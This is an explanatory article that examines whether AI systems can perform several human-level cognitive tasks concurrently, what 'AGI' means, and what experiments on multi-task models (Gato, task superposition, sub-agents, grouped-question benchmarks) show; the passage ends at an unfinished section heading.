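# Can AI systems do several human-level cognitive tasks at once, and how far are they from artificial general intelligence?

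## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is built for one task or one family of tasks, such as a chess engine, a translation program or software that predicts protein structures. According to METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing by a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, several AI companies have said they intend to build AGI. Most encyclopedias and glossaries state that nobody has built it yet, and many also describe every AI system in use today as narrow.

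Sources word the claim differently. *Artificial general intelligence*, an undated reference entry from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, calls AGI "a research objective rather than an existing technology". Larson (2023), in *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, an encyclopedia entry that EBSCO distributes, reports that AGI did not exist as of 2023. The entry still gives that date, although a later update mentions GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. *artificial general intelligence*, an undated glossary entry from the software vendor H2O.ai, makes the stronger claim that AI "is capable of performing a single task at a time".

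These are two different claims, because a system could do a dozen kinds of cognitive work as well as a person and still fall short of AGI, which covers most or all kinds. So even if AGI does not exist, it does not follow that AI can do only one thing. H2O.ai's sentence is also ambiguous. "At a time" suggests doing tasks simultaneously, but in the rest of the sentence the vendor complains about range, saying that AI is useless outside its programmed function.

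Whether an AI system does several tasks depends on how tasks are counted. Larson classes both chatbots and chess programs as narrow AI because each is limited to its own kind of task. Larson's example of a chatbot is GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which Larson says writes conversational text but cannot play chess at a high level. Yet in the same entry, Larson says GPT-4 also writes song lyrics, describes images and answers exam questions that contain diagrams. These are one task only if "generating text" counts as one task, which would also make writing a novel and writing tax advice the same task.

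### Three readings of "several tasks at once"

On the breadth reading, the phrase means that one system has several human-level abilities, even if it uses them at different times. On the concurrency reading, it means that one system works on several separate tasks in the same request or the same stretch of time. On the integration reading, it means that one system combines several abilities in a single task that needs them all. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, divides cognition into ten faculties. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues argue that integration matters because human faculties overlap and build on one another, so separate scores for each don't measure how well a system combines them.

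Stockfish, a chess engine that no human can beat, does not satisfy the claim on any of the three readings. Its only ability is playing chess. A user can run it on forty games in parallel, but those are all the same task, and its play uses no other human-level skill.

Suppose a chatbot drafts a contract in the morning and debugs a program in the afternoon, each as well as a competent professional would. It passes on the breadth reading. The example provides no evidence about concurrency, because the two jobs never overlapped, and almost none about integration, because the debugging didn't depend on the contract. Integration would be needed to turn the contract's payment terms into working billing code and find where the code doesn't match the terms.

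A person who drives while chatting to a passenger meets the criteria for breadth and concurrency, at least on a quiet road. If they are talking about last night's film, the driver doesn't show integration, because the conversation contributes nothing to the steering. If the passenger starts reading out directions, the driver does show integration, because listening and steering are now parts of one task.

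Two people may disagree about whether the same chatbot can do several things at once because one means breadth (handling many kinds of task) and the other means concurrency (working on several tasks at the same time). The two claims need different evidence. Exam results in many subjects are relevant to breadth, but testing concurrency requires an experiment in which the tasks overlap.

### Human level: which humans, how reliably, with what tools

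The meaning of "human level" depends on which people an AI system is compared with, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed two different groups. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare systems with adults who already have the relevant skill, so only literate adults who are fluent in English count for writing in English. Burnell and colleagues would instead recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They want the sample to capture the wide range of human ability but include only people who have the knowledge that real-world tasks draw on, which typically comes with adulthood and schooling.

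The choice of comparison group can reverse a result. Most adults cannot program, so a model that writes a clumsy but working script would probably beat the median member of the sample that Burnell and colleagues have in mind. Compared with working programmers' scripts, the same script might rank near the bottom. Nobody is at once a median lawyer, radiologist, programmer and Portuguese translator, so a system that reached the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks would have a wider range than any living person. Morris and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they note that people perform unevenly across tasks but are still generally intelligent.

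Reliability is separate from the average score. Burnell and colleagues warn that one system, given the same task several times, can produce very different results, particularly when the task has many steps. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish ten steps without an error in only about 35% of attempts, if the errors are independent. Morris and colleagues hold that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough for its generality to count. They also discuss the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition of AGI, which requires reliability comparable to a person's.

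The comparison depends on which tools people and machines may use. Burnell and colleagues want both to work from the same instructions, answer in the same format and have access to the same tools. Morris and colleagues leave open which tools to allow and suggest that it may depend on the task. For self-driving cars, they would prefer a comparison with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative. Burnell and colleagues would also measure speed, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. They keep speed separate from the cognitive scores because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

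### What counts as cognitive

Morris and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean non-physical. They include metacognition, such as the ability to learn a new task or to recognise when to ask for help. They say physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not required for AGI. Marcus has proposed both understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen as tests of AGI, but only the first is a cognitive task under this definition.

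The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that cognitive and physical intelligence can be separated so cleanly. Even people who distinguish the two give her doubt some support. Morris and colleagues allow that a system may need a body in the physical world to acquire the knowledge for some cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robotic limbs among the abilities to assess in a taxonomy they describe as cognitive. Driving shows why the two are hard to separate, since it requires both turning the wheel, which is physical, and judging whether the van ahead is about to pull out, which is cognitive.

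The line between cognitive and physical tasks matters little for tests of language models, which mostly involve text, images and computer use. It matters more for a claim that AI matches people at most work, because much work involves manual tasks.

### Definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" goes back to a 1997 conference paper on military technology by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. *Nanotechnology and International Security* considers how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might affect the balance of power. It describes systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in nearly any industrial or military operation. Morris and colleagues object to the comparison with the brain. Today's neural networks have succeeded without learning the way people do, which suggests that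 a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it.

In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a book. Burnell and colleagues quote the book's definition, which includes a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created. Morris and colleagues summarize what Legg and Goertzel meant as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They add that this does not specify which tasks or which people.

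OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because economic value can be measured, but Morris and colleagues see two weaknesses in it. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined market value. A system might also be capable of valuable work but never do it, for legal or social reasons, so a definition based on realised value would not distinguish what a system can do from what people let it do.

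OpenAI's definition of AGI has varied. Its page *Our vision for the future of AGI*, online in 2024, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work or autonomy. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the company's 2026 statement of principles puts less emphasis on AGI. Other definitions are based on economic results instead of abilities. METR lists two of them, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. For its own briefing, METR chose a demanding definition, AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last for months.

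Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, tried to clarify this by replacing the single threshold for AGI with a grid. One axis is generality, or breadth, which is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. The other is performance, or depth, which is how well it does a task compared with people. The table gives their levels, with examples they describe as approximate.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
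|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | crowdsourced human labour |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | not yet achieved |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
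| 4, Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | not yet achieved |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better or worse on the rest. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and short of 100%. They also distinguish what a system can do from what its users get out of it. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that produced its best results.

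In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of the day Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, and Emerging at most others, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The September 2025 version of the paper renames Level 4 but keeps the 2023 rating, which is no guide to the models of late 2026. The grid has lasted better than the rating because it lets people disagree about AGI without misunderstanding each other. Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition of AGI at Competent and the one in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared that the language models of the time were already AGI, since generality was what mattered. Morris and colleagues place that standard at Emerging.

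So three parties can agree on what a system does and still give three different answers to whether it is AGI. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Musser attributes much of the present confusion to people merging the two axes. He points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now say "AGI" when they mean something smarter than any human. OpenAI has suggested that AGI may have arrived with its latest model, Astra, but no one can assess that claim without first choosing one of these definitions.

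### Models and the systems around them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, often along with images and sound, and produces its output one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word. Burnell and colleagues treat reading text as tokens as a form of perception that people do not have. It loses some information, as models' difficulties with spelling show. Many current models write reasoning tokens before they answer, which are intermediate text in which they work through the problem. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, including the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far.

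An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code or using a browser. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during a test or a job. IEEE describes this general setup as a model inside a planning loop, with tools and external memory, which lets it break a long task into parts and act on the results.

It is unsettled whether to judge the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues favour the whole system, including any built-in tools, mainly for practical reasons. Companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and the components may be hard to separate, so isolating the core model will become harder. Even if it could be isolated, its score would describe something nobody uses, because customers get the model with its tools. They add that the human brain also has specialised modules, and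 people do not discount human abilities for that reason.

Burnell and colleagues admit that if the system is the thing under test, the intelligence testers attribute to a model depends on the harness built around it, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event, for example, tests internet search instead of memory if the system can look up the answer. They have no general solution, but recommend deciding test by test and, at a minimum, giving the human participants the same tools. That keeps the comparison fair, although the test may still not measure the ability its designers intended.

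Whether an evaluator judges the model or the whole system can decide the answer on more than one reading of the claim. If a chatbot passes every chess position to Stockfish, the system plays superhuman chess but the model alone may play poorly, which matters for breadth. The difference is even larger for concurrency. A harness can give twenty copies of a model a different job each, so the system does twenty tasks at once while each copy does one. Two evaluators could record opposite results for the same run if one judges the model and the other judges the system.

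## How one model does many tasks, and whether it does them at the same time

DeepMind's Gato was an early example of one neural network doing many unrelated kinds of work. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it on 604 tasks. Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine a network's output. At the time, researchers more commonly reused one network design across control tasks but trained separate weights for each.

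### One set of weights

Reed and colleagues first turned all their data into tokens. Pieces of words became numbers below 32,000, images became small square patches, and button presses became integers. They divided continuous quantities, such as the force in a robot's joint, into 1,024 discrete levels. A web page and a game of Breakout are then both sequences of tokens, and one network can process either.

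Gato then trained on a mix of tasks. At each step it received 512 sequences from different domains and predicted the next token at each point, and training adjusted the same 1.2 billion weights for all the tasks to reduce the error. The error counted only where the next token was text or an action, so Gato learned to write and act but not to predict what it would see.

The tokens in Gato's context window select the task by changing which token is likely to come next, without a separate switch. Because two tasks may involve the same robot arm and camera view but have different goals, Reed and colleagues began a quarter of the training sequences with an excerpt from another attempt at the same task. To run Gato on a control task after training, they gave it a successful demonstration as a prompt, and it continued in the same way.

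With this mechanism, one network can do hundreds of tasks, but not necessarily well. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a specialist system scores 100, Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, but its replies in conversation were often superficial or factually wrong.

General-purpose language models have since taken over Gato's role. They learn from much larger mixtures of text, images and often sound, and a user can select a task by describing it in a sentence. Gato's context window held only 1,024 tokens, too few to learn a new control task from a prompt, so Reed and colleagues had to train it further for each new task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the range of current models. It describes tests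 in which one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was given prompts that included an image of a face, code with a bug, and the raw sequence of a protein. The model's internal activity showed that it had recognised the face, detected the bug and identified the protein's function. In robotics, Gato's successors are often vision-language-action models, which typically start from a network already trained on images and text and then learn to output movements.

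### When one task harms another

Sharing weights can also make a model worse at some tasks, because an adjustment that reduces the error on one task may increase it on another. Researchers call it negative transfer when training on one task makes a model worse at another or slower to learn it.

Reed and colleagues tested whether earlier training helps Gato learn new tasks by leaving four tasks out of the training data. They trained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of data, gave each a few demonstrations of a left-out task, and compared them with a network that had no earlier training. Earlier training on only images and text made a simulated robot-assembly task harder to learn. It made no difference to swinging up and balancing a pole, and it helped with collecting apples in a 3D world, perhaps because that world looks fairly natural. On Atari boxing, the network without earlier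 training seemed to do better than all the others. Reed and colleagues suggest this is because boxing looks too different from the rest of the data.

A version of Gato trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 games, while the generalist Gato did so on 23. The gap may reflect negative transfer, or the generalist may have had too little practice or capacity, since Atari made up only about a fifth of its training mixture. Reed and colleagues favour the capacity explanation. They had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time.

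Interference also occurs in newer models. In *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning*, Bhat, Dehkharghani and Erdem (2026) used about 4,200 Reddit posts to train Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to detect mental health problems, label emotions, and judge whether a post was positive or negative. When they trained it on all three tasks at once, the tasks interfered and the model stopped producing answers in the required format. Training on one task after another worked better, but the order mattered. Starting with mental health problems gave the best detection of those problems, while starting with emotions gave better results on the other two tasks.

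These results come from one small model and one way of training the tasks together, and a collapse in format doesn't necessarily mean that the model could no longer tell anxiety from depression. Bhat and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a purpose-built network did better when it learned all three kinds of task than when it learned one or two. So negative transfer is a risk of training on mixed data, but these results don't show that a model must get worse at each task as it learns more of them.

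### One stream of tokens

Suppose someone asks an AI system to translate a letter, check the sum on an invoice, and watch a video feed of a loading bay for an arriving lorry. The system might do all three at the same time in at least four ways.

The simplest way is for one model to take turns. A language model can process the letter and the invoice in parallel as it reads them, but it writes its output one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. It could finish the translation and then check the sum, or alternate between them after every sentence. Alternating would look more simultaneous, but the model would work the same way.

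The video feed is harder. At 50 tokens a second, a 400-token translation takes eight seconds to write. The model would miss a lorry that arrived and left in that time unless the system added new video frames to the context while the model was writing. The model also can't keep watching once it has finished. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) point out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, lack the brain's self-sustaining activity and process information only in reaction to input. A harness would have to keep sending frames and prompting the model to check whether the lorry has come.

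Handling several tasks one after another in a single request can help or hurt a model's accuracy. *Multi-Task Inference* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 did better on two or three related sub-tasks when it received them together. But *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) reports that as more tasks share a prompt, models reason less about each one and lose accuracy on some.

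### Several tasks inside one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to a set of probabilities for the next token. The network might work on several tasks within a single pass, even if it produces its output one token at a time.

In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed examples of different tasks in one prompt to test whether a model can do them at the same time. Some examples gave the answer to an addition in numerals, and others gave it in English, French or Spanish. The prompt ended with a new sum, 91 + 83, without indicating which kind of answer to give. Llama-3 70B gave one of the four correct answers a probability of 0.52 and each of the others between 0.11 and 0.22, for a total of about 0.98. To produce these probabilities, the network must have worked out the sum and its name in three languages in the same pass.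 Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition.

They also trained a small network on one task at a time, such as copying the second character of a string or copying the sixth. When they later gave it equal numbers of examples of both, it split its probability roughly equally between the two correct answers. Among models of the same family, larger ones generally handled more tasks in parallel.

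Xiong and colleagues also proved that a seven-layer transformer can perform any given number of tasks in superposition if each layer has as many attention heads (the components that gather information from other tokens) as there are tasks. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the answers will be good. In one experiment, the task in some examples was to give the first letter of a word, and in others the last. All three large models assigned almost no probability to the last letter.

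The effect is also hard to use. Once the model writes its first token, such as the start of the French answer, it usually continues with only that task. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse, and they suggest that new decoding methods that draw several streams of text from one pass might avoid it. Their tasks also shared a single input, whereas the letter, the invoice and the video feed are three separate inputs, and each may need many steps of work.

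Two later papers examined whether a model can follow several lines of reasoning at once if it doesn't have to commit to one token at each step. In a method called Soft Thinking, the model's next input is a weighted blend of the likely tokens instead of a single token. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, gave a model blends of 60% one token and 40% another. Traces of both lines of reasoning appeared in the first two or three layers, but the stronger one then dominated.

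Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that replacing a blend with its most likely token made almost no difference to the network's internal state. But their blends were already very uneven, on average about as uneven as a 96–4 split between two tokens, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiment by Wu and colleagues better tests whether a model can keep two options open.

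Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did find signs of parallel exploration in small networks trained from scratch to reason without words. On a logic puzzle, removing the wordless steps cut one network's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. In ordinary language models adapted to the same method, removing them lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. They think that training on next-token prediction teaches a model to commit to a single token. If so, the collapse to a single route comes from training, and a different kind of training might avoid it. However, both papers study alternative routes through one problem, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether a model can do separate tasks at once.

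Work at Anthropic comes closer to showing that a model can do several tasks at the same time. Gurnee and colleagues built a tool that shows which words a model is disposed to say, including words it never writes. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote the numbers while concepts such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" were active internally. In another experiment, which Dehaene and Naccache describe, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. The tool showed 9 and then 7, neither of which was in the sentence.

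So a model can apparently do a small calculation while it writes about something else. In the loading-bay example, it might check a very simple sum while translating and report the result afterwards. But for an invoice with forty lines, a model would normally write out intermediate steps, which would have to share the same output stream with the translation. Gurnee and colleagues also say that their tool is imperfect and captures only part of what the model represents.

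### Copies and sub-agents

Running several instances of the model at once is a much easier way to do tasks concurrently. A company that serves a language model can process many users' requests together on the same hardware. The requests use the same weights, but each has its own context, and nothing passes between them. One instance could translate the letter while a second checks the invoice and a third receives the video frames, so the translation wouldn't delay the watching.

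These copies don't share information with each other, so if the invoice copy finds an error that the letter should mention, the translating copy won't have that information. The user or other software has to divide the work and combine the results.

In a system with sub-agents, a model does that job as well. A lead agent reads the request and writes instructions for each part. The harness starts a separate model run for each set of instructions, and the runs work in parallel. Each run returns its results as text, and the lead agent uses them to write an answer or give further instructions.

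The lead agent could start the translation and the invoice check, assign the video feed to a third agent, and have the letter changed if the sum turned out to be wrong. This lets the system combine the tasks to a limited extent, depending on what information the agents pass to one another. A sub-agent usually works from the instructions and files it receives, not from the lead agent's full context. If the lead agent's instructions leave out that the customer disputes one line of the invoice, the sub-agent may check the arithmetic correctly but not address the dispute.

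As a whole, the system does all three jobs concurrently, although each run of the model still produces only one stream of tokens.

### Listening while talking, seeing while moving

Some speech models, called full-duplex models, can listen while they talk. An ordinary voice assistant waits until the user stops speaking before replying. A full-duplex model processes short slices of incoming sound while it speaks, so it can stop when the user interrupts or keep talking when the user only says "mm-hm".

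Robot models do something similar with sight and movement. Gato controlled a robot arm at 20 steps a second, or one every 50 milliseconds. At each step, it received camera images and the arm's position, generated the tokens for one movement, and sent the movement to the robot. The model alternates between processing images and producing movements, but so quickly that the robot appears to see and move at the same time.

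A larger network may choose better movements but compute them too slowly for this loop. Reed and colleagues therefore limited Gato to about 1.2 billion weights, and they expected better hardware to raise the limit.

A robot that watches a block while reaching for it is evidence for the integration reading more than for concurrency, because it watches in order to reach. The same goes for listening during a conversation. To handle the loading-bay request concurrently, a model would have to take in video frames while writing the translation, even though the frames have nothing to do with the letter. A loop that adds frames between output tokens makes this possible in principle. We would need experiments to find out whether the model would still translate well or notice the lorry promptly.

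### How people manage two tasks

People are often bad at doing two demanding things at once. Psychologists study this with pairs of simple tasks, such as pressing one of two keys according to the pitch of a tone and saying a word according to which letter appears on a screen. If the letter appears soon after the tone, people respond to the letter more slowly than usual. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, and Dehaene and Naccache put it at hundreds of milliseconds. The delay is a dual-task cost, meaning a loss in speed or accuracy from doing a second task as well.

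One explanation, called a central bottleneck, is that people can perceive one signal while they respond to another but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose that perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing takes 200 and moving takes 100, so that either task alone takes 400. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the participant has perceived it by 150 milliseconds after the tone, but is still choosing a response to the tone until 300. The response to the letter then comes at 600 milliseconds, which is 550 after the letter appeared instead of 400. Each further millisecond between the tone and the letter shortens the delay by a millisecond, until there is no delay at a separation of 200 milliseconds.

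Psychologists disagree about whether this bottleneck is a fixed feature of the mind. David Meyer and David Kieras argued that people can choose two responses in parallel but often delay the second as a strategy, for instance because the experimenter has told them to prioritize the first. This matters for the comparison with AI because people might do much better with different instructions or more practice if the delay is a strategy, whereas no amount of practice would let them do such tasks fully concurrently if the bottleneck is fixed.

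Dehaene and Naccache argue that the brain has a bottleneck. They hold that a "global workspace" makes selected information available to many mental processes, and that the brain can attend to only one representation at a time. In a well-known example, people who are concentrating on something else can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

They also compare this limit with Claude's. Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 concepts active at once in the part of the model they studied, against the three or four items that people usually hold in working memory. But many of the 25 were redundant, and later analyses found only about six coherent ideas, with one or two in each layer. When the model had to keep a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance fell moderately. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that Claude's capacity is limited, but say it is unclear whether the limits resemble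 people's. They had discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress, so their commentary is not fully independent.

A person who got the loading-bay request would probably take turns too, looking up from the letter now and then and perhaps missing the lorry. If "human level" required full attention to all three jobs at every moment, most people would fail. A fairer test would give people and AI systems the same jobs and the same time, and measure how much worse each does than when doing the jobs separately. It would also make sense to compare a system that has three sub-agents with a team of three people.

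## Experiments that give a model several tasks at once

The simplest test of concurrency compares a model's accuracy on several tasks given in one prompt with its accuracy on the same tasks given in separate prompts. If accuracy is lower on the shared prompt, the difference is called a dual-task cost. Running each task on a separate copy of the model would avoid this drop, so these experiments test what one copy can do.

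### Related tasks can help each other

In an early comparison in 2024, Son and colleagues gave GPT-4 several sub-tasks either in separate requests or all in one. Their benchmark has 25 composite tasks with 200 examples each. Each task combines two or three sub-tasks, such as classifying a text, doing a sum or answering a multiple-choice question. An example counted as correct only if GPT-4 got every sub-task right.

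GPT-4 reportedly did up to 12.4% better with the sub-tasks combined. This figure seems to be the difference between its combined score on one half of the benchmark (43.2%) and its score on the whole benchmark when the sub-tasks were sent as separate requests (30.8%). Its combined score on the whole benchmark was 42.9%, so the like-for-like gain is 12.1 percentage points. A difference between the two halves of the benchmark matters more than this small correction.

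GPT-4 gained 17.4 points on the 13 composite tasks in which each sub-task depends on the one before it. It gained 6.8 points on the other 12, whose sub-tasks concern the same material but have no fixed order. Son and colleagues also tried 11 pairs with weaker connections, mostly involving translation and summarization, and scored them from 0 to 1 by overlap with a reference text. On these, GPT-4's final score was 0.39 with separate requests and 0.38 with combined ones, and its score on the first sub-task fell from 0.47 to 0.39. The gain therefore seems to come largely from the relation between the sub-tasks, although the three sets also differ in difficulty and scoring.

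Son and colleagues suggest that a later sub-task gives the model clues about how to answer an earlier one. They read 107 examples that GPT-4 got right only when it was given the sub-tasks together. In a quarter of these, GPT-4 had given no answer when it was given the sub-task separately, apparently because none seemed plausible. When the sub-tasks were combined, the follow-up question implied that an answer existed, so GPT-4 chose one. It visibly used information from a later sub-task or planned ahead in only 9% of the examples, and 58% showed no particular pattern.

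Using one sub-task to interpret another is closer to integration than to concurrency, and GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so its scores are out of date. The result is still a useful warning that an experiment with related tasks can hide the loss in performance from doing them together, because the tasks may help each other more than they interfere.

### Ten questions in one prompt

A better test of concurrency uses unrelated tasks that the model can already do. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* describes such a test on eight models, including Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 5. A team from TU Munich and MIT gave each model every question alone three times and kept only the questions it got right every time. They then combined these questions, without rewording them, into prompts of 3, 6, 10 or 20 questions and asked the model to answer them in order.

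A model can answer a question correctly three times in a row partly by luck. If its chance of answering correctly is 80%, it has about an even chance of getting three in a row, and after doing so it will tend to score lower on that question in later tests. The team therefore reran the single questions and used the new scores as the baseline.

They also scored each question separately, which matters because errors accumulate across a group. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, alone or in a group, and its errors are independent. Its chance of getting all ten questions right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even though it still answers an average of 9.5 correctly and grouping has not made any question harder. If errors only accumulated, the accuracy per question would be the same at every group size.

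Accuracy per question did fall. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. When ten of them shared a prompt, Opus 5 lost about 7 points on questions it had answered correctly three times out of three. Small open models lost more, especially those trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. Responses to ten of these questions used on average about 8% of the available tokens, so lack of space does not explain the losses.

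The team also ran GPQA-Diamond without selecting questions, in random groups of six. The table gives the results for five of the eight models.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy in groups of six | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | −18% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | −36% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | −67% |
| R1 Llama 8B | 47.7% | 32.1% | −76% |
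| R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | −80% |

Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points here before rounding, or fewer than two of the 196 questions. The 7-point loss came from groups of a different size and a different set of questions, so comparing the two results does not show how quickly the loss grows between six questions and ten. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference. If a model always answers a question correctly alone, its score on that question can only fall in a group, whereas it may get a question right in a group that it usually gets wrong alone, which would offset a loss elsewhere.

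Grouping easy questions raised most models' accuracy, by up to 6.7 points. This held for both one-word factual questions the team wrote, such as the capital of a country or the symbol of a chemical element, and yes-or-no questions that need a little common sense. The team suggests that models overthink easy questions when given them one at a time.

One model, R1 Qwen3 8B, scored 81.5% on the one-word questions, but only 28.6% when they came in groups of six. It often didn't follow the required answer format, so the scoring program couldn't read its answers. That is a failure for a user who needs a clean list, but it doesn't mean the model could no longer recall facts such as the capital of Peru.

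### Less reasoning for each question

The team attributes the losses to models reasoning less about each question when there are more of them. To measure this, they labelled the questions Q01, Q02 and so on, and told the models to give a question's label whenever they turned to it, so that the reasoning tokens for each question could be counted.

Let T(k) be the number of reasoning tokens a model spends on a question in a group of k, so that T(1) is the number it spends on the question alone. The team found that the ratio r(k) = T(k)/T(1) approximately follows a power law:

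r(k) = k^m

If the exponent m were 0, each question would get as much reasoning as it does alone, and if it were −1, the model would divide one question's worth of reasoning among the whole group. The team fitted the law separately for seven open models on six datasets, and the median exponent was −0.54, about halfway between these cases. At that exponent, each question in a group of ten gets about 29% of its usual reasoning (10^−0.54 ≈ 0.29). The table gives the values for the other group sizes.

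| Questions in the prompt | Reasoning per question, compared with alone | Total reasoning, compared with one question alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 38% | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 times |
| 20 | 20% | 4.0 times |

The exponent ranged from −0.88 to −0.04. For Qwen3.8 27B, the most recent of the seven open models, the median was −0.15, which leaves each of ten questions with 71% of its usual reasoning. The team did not fit the law to Opus 5, but that model's output per question fell by only 18% in groups of six, while the overall median exponent would mean a 62% cut in reasoning. The 29% figure therefore describes a typical small open model and probably overstates the cut in the best current models.

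Within a group, long and short problems lose roughly the same share of their reasoning, but the loss does more harm to problems with less to spare. Suppose that a model working on each problem alone uses 8,000 tokens on one that needs 6,000, and 1,000 on another that needs 200. In a group of ten, at the median exponent, they get about 2,300 and 290 tokens, which is too few for the first problem but still enough for the second. The team calls problems like the first fragile, and in their data these were mostly the ones with long reasoning when the model worked on them alone.

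To test whether shorter reasoning can cause such losses, the team gave models one question at a time and cut off the reasoning at the length it had reached when the question was in a group. Accuracy fell in the same pattern, with the largest losses on long problems. It fell further than in the groups, perhaps because a model that shortens its own reasoning can still reach a conclusion, while one that is cut off may not. The result supports the team's explanation, but they say they don't know why models shorten their reasoning.

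Training affects how much accuracy a model loses when it shortens its reasoning. The team tested three versions of an open model, OLMo 3 7B, from successive training stages. All three shortened their reasoning at similar rates as groups grew, but the final version, which had gone through reinforcement learning, lost much less accuracy for the same reduction.

Which questions are fragile also depends on the model. When one model was given groups of different sizes, it got largely the same questions wrong, with a correlation of 0.81 between the losses. Between different models, the correlation was only 0.24. Opus 5 may therefore get a question wrong in a group when Qwen gets it right, even though both can answer it alone.

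### Grouping questions by fragility

Because each model's fragile questions are fairly stable, the team could put them in small groups or prompts of their own and put robust questions in large groups. On GPQA-Diamond, random groups of six had lowered the eight models' scores by an average of 10.5 points. Grouping by fragility removed this loss and still used 33% fewer tokens than asking every question separately. Averaged over seven datasets, it used 43% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

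For Opus 5, grouping by fragility reduced the loss from 0.9 points to 0.4 and saved 24% of output tokens. With hard problems, however, the method avoids losses largely by not combining them. On a set of competition mathematics problems, performance fell on nearly every problem even in groups of three, so the method kept almost all of them separate.

It also requires running each question many times beforehand to find out how fragile it is, so the team trained a simple program to predict fragility from a question's wording. With these predictions, the average loss was at most half a point on every dataset, and the average saving was 31%. The program worked less well for Opus 5, which lost 2.0 points and saved almost nothing, but the team had fewer trials of that model to train the program on.

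### A second job of a different kind

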